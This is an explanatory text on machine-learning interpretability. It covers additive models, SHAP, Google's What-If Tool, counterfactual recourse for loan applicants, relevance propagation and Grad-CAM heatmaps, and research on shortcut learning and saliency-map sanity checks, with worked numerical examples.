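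Correlated inputs make such edits harder. The pneumonia data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often occur with asthma. Suppose the effect of better treatment is −0.5 and training splits it into −0.3 for asthma and −0.2 for wheezing. Deleting the asthma term leaves the −0.2 for wheezing. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because the wheezing term might then take on the whole −0.5, and a doctor would be less likely to find that suspicious.

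The split can also depend on the training algorithm. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different algorithms can produce equally accurate additive models with different or even contradictory curves. Models that used only a few inputs could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. They concluded that tree-based additive models, the kind used in both medical examples here, were the most trustworthy. Even so, before editing a curve, it is worth checking whether it keeps its shape under a second algorithm.

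### SHAP, for models that are not additive

Most neural networks and tree-based models have no shape functions to inspect. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which produces a similar display for any model. For a given prediction, SHAP assigns each input a share of the difference from the average prediction, using a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players.

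Suppose a model has two inputs, age and a blood test, and its average predicted risk is 10%. It predicts 24% for one patient, and SHAP divides the 14-point difference between the two inputs. The expected prediction would be 16% if only her age were known and 12% if only her blood test were known. How much each input adds depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages each input's contribution over both orders.

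| Order | Points added by age | Points added by blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 6 | 8 |
| Blood test first | 12 | 2 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 9 | 5 |

The two values add up to 14, as they must. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of sharing meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But 46 inputs have about 70 trillion combinations, so programs use approximations or shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

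Correlated inputs are a problem here too. Most models can't make a prediction from age alone, so the program fills in the blood test with values from the data and averages the model's predictions. Common approximations treat the inputs as independent and draw these values from patients of all ages. They may give a 20-year-old the kidney function of a 90-year-old, so the explanation depends partly on the model's predictions for unrealistic patients.

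A dependence plot shows the SHAP values of one input, such as age, with a dot for each patient. If the model is additive and the program treats inputs as independent, the dots fall exactly on the shape function. For other models the dots usually scatter, because the effect of age varies with the patient's other inputs. A user can spot a suspicious drop in the plot, but redrawing the plot can't repair the model, since the plot only describes it.

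### How data scientists read the charts

The doctors who edited the sepsis and pneumonia models worked with expert colleagues. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested what data scientists find when they use such charts alone. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six participants had an additive model with its curves, and five had a tree-based model with SHAP charts. The task contained six common problems.

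| Problem | Participants who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994 and may not fit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to plan improvements from | 8 |
| Many high earners have a false age of 38, the average, in place of a missing value | 4 |
| Education appears in two columns, so each looks less important | 3 |
| Working hours are cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
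| Federal employees appear under three different names | 1 |

The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, so these counts are generous. The false ages created a sharp spike in the age chart, much like the oddities in the pneumonia curves, and most participants did not question it. One said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income and, though not sure why, concluded that it made sense. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

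In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 1.9% could accurately describe what the vertical axis of a shape function or dependence plot measured, and 47.6% did not understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. People who used the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people who used SHAP.

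Kaur and colleagues showed half of the respondents charts with the input names scrambled, so that the least important inputs appeared at the top. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Few people in any group voiced a specific suspicion, and about two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready for deployment. Those with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

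One obvious remedy is to make the charts interactive so that people explore them instead of glancing at them. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Gone Bad* with 119 practitioners and the same census data. One group had no ready-made charts, so they had to write or find code to examine the model. Two groups had fixed charts, and two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which also let users change the inputs of a single case. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

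| Group | Average minutes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made charts | 19.7 | 59% |
| Additive model, fixed charts | 3.9 | 44% |
| SHAP, fixed charts | 4.6 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so blind guessing would score 40%. The groups with charts scored barely higher. They were not guessing, but often picked the wrong answer that looked most obvious in the chart. Interactivity made the work more tiring but no more accurate, and participants complained of too many colours, words and switches.

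The group without charts used more hints than the groups with fixed charts, which may have helped. But the groups with interactive tools used at least as many hints and still scored about 41%. A more likely reason is that people who had to build their own displays read the documentation, wrote code and thought about what they were looking at. Five questions on one familiar dataset can't show that charts are harmful in general, and none of the participants had the reason to care about the answers that a doctor would have.

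Kaur and colleagues therefore propose tools that require some effort, for instance by asking users to write code or drawing attention to uncertainty and possible errors. They found that participants who were less confident and more suspicious of the data gave more accurate answers. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be less confident to begin with. The experiment did not test a tool designed to make users doubt what they saw.

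## Testing changes to an income or loan decision

A user can test a model by changing a fact about a person, running the model again and seeing whether the decision changes. Google's What-If Tool lets people do this without writing code. It needs a trained model and a set of cases, and it works with almost any kind of model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) describe a session using US census data. They load data on 500 people and two models that predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. One is a neural network and the other is a linear model, which gives each input a fixed weight.

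The tool first draws each person as a dot, placed by the two models' scores. People near the diagonal get similar scores from both, so the dots far from it are a good place to start. Wexler and colleagues pick a person whom the linear model classifies as a high earner and the network does not. They change this person's capital gain (profit from selling assets such as shares) from $3,411 to $20,000 and run the models again. The network's score rises from 0.336 to 0.991, well above the 0.5 needed to count as a high earner.

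The most similar person whom the network classifies as a high earner is slightly younger, works longer hours and has a capital gain of $0. The network treats a small gain as a sign of low income and a large gain as a sign of high income. It treats a gain of zero as nearly uninformative, because 90% of the people in the data have no gain, whether they are rich or not. This is why a larger gain should raise the score even though a similar person with no gain also scores higher. A user would still have to check the census records to learn whether people with small gains earn less.

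### Finding the nearest counterfactual

A counterfactual is a changed version of a case, or a similar case, for which the model gives a different output. The What-If Tool searches for a similar case among the people already loaded. It measures how much two people differ by adding up a distance for each input. For a numeric input, the distance is the difference between their values divided by that input's standard deviation. For a category, the distance is 0 if the two people match, and otherwise it is the probability that two people picked at random from the data would match.

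Suppose the standard deviation among a lender's applicants is $20,000 for income and $10,000 for loan amount. Of these applicants, 60% rent and 40% own their home. Two random applicants match on housing with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so a mismatch adds 0.52 to the distance between applicants. The model refuses Ana and approves Ben and Carla.

| Applicant | Income | Loan | Housing | Distance from Ana |
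|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (refused) | $40,000 | $15,000 | Rents | |
| Ben (approved) | $56,000 | $15,000 | Rents | 0.8 + 0 + 0 = 0.80 |
| Carla (approved) | $44,000 | $13,000 | Owns | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.52 = 0.92 |

Ben is the nearest counterfactual, which suggests that Ana needs a higher income. But the tool also offers a second measure, the square root of the sum of the squared distances. By this measure, Ben's distance is still 0.80, but Carla's falls to 0.59, so she becomes the nearest. This happens because squaring gives several small differences less weight than one large difference with the same total.

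Neither measure accounts for how hard a change is to make. Moving from renting to owning counts the same as earning another $10,400. Changing a category with many possible values counts for very little, because two random people rarely share the same value.

### Partial dependence plots

The user can open a partial dependence plot to examine one input across its whole range. For one person, the tool replaces the input with ten equally spaced values, from the lowest in the data to the highest, and plots the model's score for each. A global version does this for everyone and averages the scores at each value. The resulting plot resembles a shape function, but it can also be used for models that are not additive.

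A plot with only ten points can miss changes in the score between them. Capital gains in the census data run up to about $100,000, so the default points would be about $11,000 apart, and the network's low scores for small gains could fall between the first two. The user can set a narrower range, but would first have to suspect that the plot is missing something. The global plot can also hide an effect because it averages across applicants. If a larger loan raises one applicant's score by 0.2 and lowers another's by 0.2, the plot is flat, although the loan amount affects both scores.

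### Moving the threshold

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a model's score into a decision. If a lender lowers the threshold, it makes more loans to people who will not repay but refuses fewer people who would. The user can enter how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other, and the tool computes the best threshold for the loaded cases.

It can also set a separate threshold for each group to meet a chosen definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires the model to give the favourable label to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity usually means giving that label to the same share of the people in each group who truly belong in the favourable class, though Wexler and colleagues' table instead defines it by the share of favourable labels that are correct. Equal accuracy requires the same share of correct predictions for each group.

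In the census sample, 29% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners, and at a threshold of 0.5 both models gave far more men than women the high-earner label. To reach demographic parity, the tool raised the threshold for men to about 0.75 and lowered the one for women to between 0.3 and 0.4. One of the two models then gave these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 339 | 161 |
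| Actual high earners | 97 | 18 |
| Labelled as high earners | 41 (12%) | 19 (12%) |
| Actual high earners found | 37 (38%) | 12 (67%) |
| Correct predictions | 81.1% | 91.9% |

The model now labels the same share of men and women as high earners, but it misses most of the high-earning men and only a third of the high-earning women, so it fails the test of equal opportunity. It also fails the test of equal accuracy. The table shows the conflict, but someone still has to decide which definition of fairness suits the purpose, and a lender would also have to check whether the law allows different thresholds for men and women.

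In an early version, moving the threshold rearranged all the dots on the screen. Users found this confusing, so the designers replaced the dots in this view with a curve and tables of errors.

### What users found in their own models

Wexler and colleagues report three real uses. In one, a researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 cases from a model already in service. The partial dependence plot for one input was flat for every case, although the researcher had expected this input to matter a great deal. A bug had been preventing the input from reaching the model for some time, and the researcher fixed it.

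A software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a patient's next reading on a health measure from an earlier reading. The first version almost always gave higher predictions. The engineer plotted its training data and saw that, unlike in the second version's data, the later reading was nearly always higher than the earlier one. The code that prepared the data had swapped the two readings. Accuracy scores had not exposed the mistake because the same code had prepared the test data, so the model still scored well.

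The third group, students at MIT, trained a linear model on more than 150,000 records of stops by the Boston police to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person. As the students expected, age, gender and race mattered. But for many cases, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the date, the time and the officer. The students concluded that the officer was the most important input.

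The distance formula favours the conclusion that the officer matters most. A police force has many officers, so two random records rarely share one, and changing the officer therefore adds almost nothing to the distance. As a result, the tool will tend to offer counterfactuals with a different officer even if other changes would also reverse the prediction. The students could reverse many predictions by changing the officer alone, which shows that the officer can matter to the model but not that it matters more than anything else.

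The tool's makers chose to report these successes. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, practitioners who used the What-If Tool answered questions about a census model no better than those who used fixed charts. Unlike those practitioners, the researcher and the engineer had the advantage of working on their own models and knowing roughly what the charts should look like.

### Letting applicants explore before they apply

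Google's team hoped journalists and activists would use the tool, but found that it suited people who already had a model, a dataset and some experience, all of which a loan applicant usually lacks.

*Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021) contrasts two kinds of interface for mortgage applicants. A retrospective interface explains a refusal afterwards, while a prospective one lets applicants adjust the inputs beforehand and see what the decision would be. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said on the podcast *Experiencing Data* that he had seen few successful explanations after the fact. He would rather prevent confusion by leading people through a decision step by step, as tax software does. His article in *Communications of the ACM* is less critical of explanations and describes exploration as a complement to them.

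Some public websites already work this way. Microsoft's design guidance page *NerdWallet* shows a calculator from the personal finance site NerdWallet. Users change the house price, rent, interest rate and number of years to see whether renting or buying is better for them. The site has no reason to hide its calculation, but lenders do. They worry that applicants will game the system, according to Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*.

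Some evidence suggests that adjustable inputs help people understand a decision. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested 199 people online with a simple model for graduate school admissions. Some participants could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others browsed 20 fixed profiles. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how the model added up its score. A control group saw only a list of the inputs. Everyone answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more.

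| Interface | Correct answers, of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of inputs only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable inputs | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable inputs and bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Participants who could adjust the inputs answered about two more questions correctly but took nearly five minutes longer. The extra time may explain some of the gain, and even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong. None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the model. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such a decision at all, and understanding the machine better would not change that.

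An applicant can also ask the software to suggest changes. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for additive models that lets people say which changes they could make. Suppose a refused applicant's score is 0.5 below the threshold, and each possible change has a penalty that reflects its size or difficulty. A smaller loan would add 0.4 to the score with a penalty of 0.3, lower credit card use would add 0.3 with a penalty of 0.4, and a higher income would add 0.6 with a penalty of 0.9. Taking a smaller loan and using the card less would raise the score enough with the lowest total penalty, 0.7. If the applicant marks the loan amount as impossible to change, the plan with the lowest penalty is to earn more.

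In an online study, 41 people pretended to be refused applicants to LendingClub, a real lending site. 33 chose a plan that reflected their stated preferences, and 8 chose a generic plan. Participants took a median of three rounds of suggestions to find a plan they liked. Their preferences differed widely. The loan amount was "very easy" to change in six of the chosen plans and "impossible" in nine. Most participants also tried values of their own, usually for inputs that the suggested plans did not change.

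Seven of the 41 participants reported plans that made no sense to them. One got a plan to borrow $13 more and another plan to borrow $1,613 less. Another participant found that the model would approve a loan for a wedding but not for home improvement. The extra $13 probably moved the loan across a small step in the model's curve, like the unexplained jumps in the pneumonia curves. These participants knew little about machine learning, but the decision was about "their own" loan and the researchers had asked them to report anything strange. A lender could learn a good deal from such reports.

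### When a counterfactual is bad advice

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual shows people what result they need to reach but not how to reach it. If a lender's model would approve Ana with $5,000 more income and everything else unchanged, she might change jobs to get the raise. But that would reset her years with her employer to zero, and the model might refuse her again. Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the easiest action that would get her approved after accounting for its side effects. This requires knowledge of cause and effect that the model doesn't contain.

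Statistical nearness is a poor guide to which changes people can make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of an applicant with a high school diploma whom the software advises to get a master's degree. It proposes that people first rule out unacceptable changes, then compare the rest by distance. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes research that makes this a problem for the designer to solve, for example by training models so that refused applicants in different groups have similar chances of reversing the decision.

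Even a feasible suggestion can be worse than a vaguer one. Upadhyay and colleagues had participants act as career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had turned down for an internship. The counsellors chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, but some courses ran only in certain semesters, which the algorithm did not account for. Some counsellors saw a counterfactual, which named changes that would lead to acceptance, while others saw "reason codes", which listed the inputs that had counted most against the student. Both led to similar rates of acceptance, but when the suggested courses clashed with the timetable, students whose counsellors saw counterfactuals got in later. In another experiment, counsellors who saw two counterfactuals got more students accepted than those who saw reason codes, but their students again got in later when the courses clashed with the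 timetable. Participants still liked reason codes least, so the preferences in the GAM Coach study are weak evidence that its plans would help real applicants.

Counterfactuals may be more useful to the people who make the decisions. Cau (2025) found that in a loan approval task, counterfactuals were harder to understand than other explanations but made participants more accurate, partly because they relied on the AI more when it was right.

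### Impossible people

Editing one input can produce a person who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. SHAP's common approximations can do the same. Partial dependence plots include such people without the user noticing. The What-If Tool's nearest-case search avoids this problem because it returns only real records.

This problem may have affected a newer tool's demonstration. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) presents SAInT, which lets domain experts train and examine models without programming. In data on 891 Titanic passengers, SAInT's explanations of two individual predictions rank sex among the strongest influences on survival, but its global chart, which measures how much the predictions vary as each input varies, ranks sex among the weakest. The software stores sex as two columns, one for male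 and one for female. If it varies them independently, as methods of this kind usually do, many of the passengers it generates for testing are both male and female, or neither, which could explain the contradiction.

Changing only a person's sex or race has a different weakness. If the score stays the same, the model does not use that input directly, but a related one such as occupation can stand in for it, as wheezing could for asthma. Removing sensitive inputs has the same limit, so someone who leaves out the column for race still has to compare the results for each racial group. *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* reports an experiment in which 34 people built models from US mortgage data, some with warnings about sensitive inputs and charts explaining the finished model.

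### Finding subgroups automatically

The What-If Tool compares subgroups defined by one or two inputs that the user chooses, and people tend to choose inputs they already suspect. For *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) interviewed an expert who had measured disparities in medical records with thousands of diagnosis codes. The expert's team had picked the codes already known to have disparities. Some users of the What-If Tool asked for an automatic search instead of choosing the inputs themselves.

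Slice Finder, an early program of this kind, searches subgroups defined by combinations of conditions, such as renters, renters under 30, and renters under 30 who want to borrow more than $20,000. It returns those that best meet its criteria, such as a high error rate. With 100 yes-or-no properties, there are 19,800 subgroups defined by two properties and about 1.3 million defined by three. At the usual 5% significance level, about 990 of the 19,800 would look significant by chance alone. Sivaraman and colleagues note that such searches scale poorly to data with hundreds or thousands of inputs.

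Divisi uses a faster approximate search and lets the user direct it. The user can rank the subgroups by error rate, size or other measures, and remove a condition from a rule to see whether it matters. A map shows which subgroups overlap, because ten alarming results may all describe the same few people. Thirteen data scientists tried Divisi while thinking aloud, and they especially valued finding that an input they had not considered was important. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these patterns they would have found without it.

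Divisi works best when the data already have a column for each relevant property. Domino and similar methods instead group cases by their embeddings, so they can find a cluster of misclassified photographs that nobody has described. Domino also describes each group in words, but Sivaraman and colleagues caution that groups found through embeddings can be hard to interpret.

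## A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Its 20 classes include horses, boats and aeroplanes. A neural network and a Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at finding the horses. The Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises the edges and textures in each part of a picture and gives each result a fixed weight. The network scored 81.6% and the older classifier 80.5% on average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the horse pictures above all the others.

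Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made heatmaps for both models. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horses and their riders. For some pictures, the older classifier's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse photographs, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags before.

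A heatmap only estimates influence, so the researchers tested the tag's effect by editing pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The older classifier found no horse in that picture, but classified it as a horse after they added the tag.

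The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data without being a sound reason for it. The test pictures in PASCAL VOC had the same tags as the training pictures, so the problem could not be detected from the classifier's accuracy score. Researchers often call models that use shortcuts "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse famous around 1900 for its supposed ability to count. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Hans got about 90% of his answers right by watching the questioner's reactions.

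The older classifier used other shortcuts too. It recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it treated a shipwreck on dry land as strong evidence against a boat. The neural network recognised the wreck by its outline. It probably avoided these shortcuts because it had first trained on ImageNet, which is much larger than PASCAL and includes zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses). It already had features for recognising horses when it started on the PASCAL pictures.

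### Relevance propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and divides it backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

R(i) = Σj R(j) × z(i, j) / z(j)

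Here R(j) is the relevance of unit j, and z(i, j) is the contribution of unit i to unit j, usually the value of unit i times the weight of the connection. z(j) is the total of all contributions to unit j. The relevance of unit i is the sum of the shares it gets from every unit j that it feeds.

Suppose a tiny network has three inputs, which respond to a horse, a tag and grass. The inputs feed two hidden units, A and B. The score for "horse" is 8, of which 6 comes through A and 2 through B.

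| Input | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tag | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Grass | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The tag supplied three quarters of A's input, so it gets three quarters of A's relevance, or 4.5. The relevances of the inputs add up to the score of 8.

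Erasing the tag from this network would lower the score by exactly 4.5. In a real network, erasing part of a picture can also switch other units on or off, so the score may change by more or less than that part's relevance. Editing the picture is therefore a necessary check on the relevance values.

Negative contributions can also make the shares much larger than the relevance being divided. If a unit receives 5 from one input and −4.9 from another, the total is only 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 50 and −49. Practical versions of the rule add a small constant to the total or treat positive and negative contributions separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions for the two models, and the one for the older classifier spread relevance evenly over whole patches of the picture. This made its heatmaps blurrier, so a close comparison of the two sets would be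 unfair, a problem the editing tests don't have.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, is another common way to make heatmaps. It works on convolutional networks, which pass small filters across a picture. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, which is the average effect on the class score of a small increase in the map's values:

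w(k) = (1/Z) × Σp ∂y / ∂A(k, p)

Here y is the class score, A(k, p) is the value of map k at position p, and Z is the number of positions. The heatmap's value at each position is then the weighted sum of the maps, with negative results set to zero:

H(p) = max(0, Σk w(k) × A(k, p))

Suppose a network has three feature maps, which respond to text, legs and wheels. Their weights for "horse" are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3.

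| Position | Text | Legs | Wheels | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Centre | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Right edge | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The bottom left corner is the hottest, as it would be for a network that relied on the tag. The program enlarges this grid to fit the picture, but in a typical network the grid has only 7 by 7 positions, so a heatmap can show that a corner matters but not whether the network used the tag or the grass beneath it. Relevance propagation gives finer detail and also works on models without convolutional layers, such as the Fisher vector classifier.

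### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole class

Looking through thousands of heatmaps one by one takes a long time, and a person can easily miss what they have in common. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps into groups:

1. The program computes a heatmap for every picture in a class.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, here 20 by 20 squares. Other sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
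3. It links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. This is called spectral clustering.
4. It uses the eigengap, explained below, to estimate how many groups there are and which classes deserve attention.
5. A person looks at the groups and decides whether each one reflects a sound reason.

To find the eigengap, the program records the links in a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. It then computes L = D − W, where D is a matrix with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of L are numbers that reflect how the links are arranged. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups that have no links to the rest.

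Four heatmaps that form two separate pairs, for example, have eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros mean two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second still points to two groups. This jump is the eigengap. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

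SpRAy found four groups in the older classifier's horse heatmaps. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The last two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The same clustering applied to the pictures themselves found only one group, because the tag covers very few pixels.

The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again was only a check on the method. SpRAy also found a shortcut that they had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and one group of heatmaps highlighted it. When they changed the type of padding, the network's output changed a lot.

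A highlighted strip along the border is much harder to dismiss when it appears in a whole group of heatmaps than in a single one, where it could pass for noise or a harmless response to the sky. Comparing accuracy scores would not have raised suspicion, since the two models performed similarly on horses, boats and aeroplanes.

SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, which is probably why the tag produced separate groups for portrait and landscape pictures. If a tag appeared in a different place in each picture, SpRAy might not group those pictures together.

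### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported models that could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way to see what such models learn, and reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They used 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one US hospital and 408 X-rays with it from scientific papers and websites. A model could do well on these data just by recognising where an X-ray came from.

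The models did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish data, which all came from one region. They expected fewer shortcuts, but these models also did much worse on the other dataset.

The researchers ruled out two other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The gap also remained when they counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish positive cases were based on laboratory tests, so some of these patients may have had no visible signs of the disease.

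Some heatmaps of what the models were using highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a pair of networks to redraw COVID-negative X-rays to look COVID-positive, and vice versa. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the side markers and borders too. The original models usually gave a redrawn image the opposite diagnosis.

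The researchers tested the side markers' effect directly by editing images, as had been done with the horse tag. They swapped the markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. This raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing the odds by about 280. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's odds by as much, and only four raised the negative one's odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray also raised the predicted odds sharply.

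Testing at other hospitals doesn't catch every shortcut. Patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from the others in both datasets, so a model could use position as a clue in either one. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease. That is plausible, since half of the performance disappeared at other hospitals and shared shortcuts probably account for some of the rest, but they did not measure how much.

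DeGrave thought these models were rarely or never used clinically, according to a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School. At least one had reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. Janizek said in the same article that a model might seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems became clear only over many.

### Heatmaps of a network with random weights

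A convincing heatmap may have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and made a new heatmap after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change.

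In the second test, they trained a new network on the training images with their labels shuffled. The network memorised more than 95% of the false labels but could only guess on new images. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | What it shows | Effect of randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a small change in each pixel would affect the score | Heatmap changes |
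| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of feature maps | Heatmap changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values removed at each layer | Random weights make almost no difference |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Random weights make almost no difference |
| Gradient times input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |

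The two methods that failed produced pictures much like those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a user could easily believe it.

The last row matters for relevance propagation because Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, in some common networks, one version of the method gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. A heatmap from that version can show a clear horse even if the network's weights are random, because the horse is already visible in the pixel values. This objection applies less to the copyright tag finding, because the heatmap highlighted a corner instead of the main object, and editing the picture confirmed that the tag mattered.

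*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the first test depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object, heatmaps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A method can therefore fail the original test and still be useful. The test also only checks whether a heatmap depends on the network's weights, so a method that passes may still highlight the wrong pixels.

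Researchers still use the original test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to heatmaps from a newer type of image model and found that the heatmaps changed greatly when the weights were random.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class in each dataset. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images changed its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. In a sound model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

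The similarity score for two heatmaps is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps were a good match for an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag, scoring 0.65 to 0.81. But the sound model's heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though that model did not rely on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore not enough to show that a model is faulty.

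The researchers also compared the two models' heatmaps on X-rays without the tag, since a user may not have images that contain the shortcut. Guided backpropagation gave similar heatmaps for both models, with a score of 0.75. The other three methods' heatmaps differed more, with scores between 0.35 and 0.39. But a user would rarely have a version of the model without the shortcut for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

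They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
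| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

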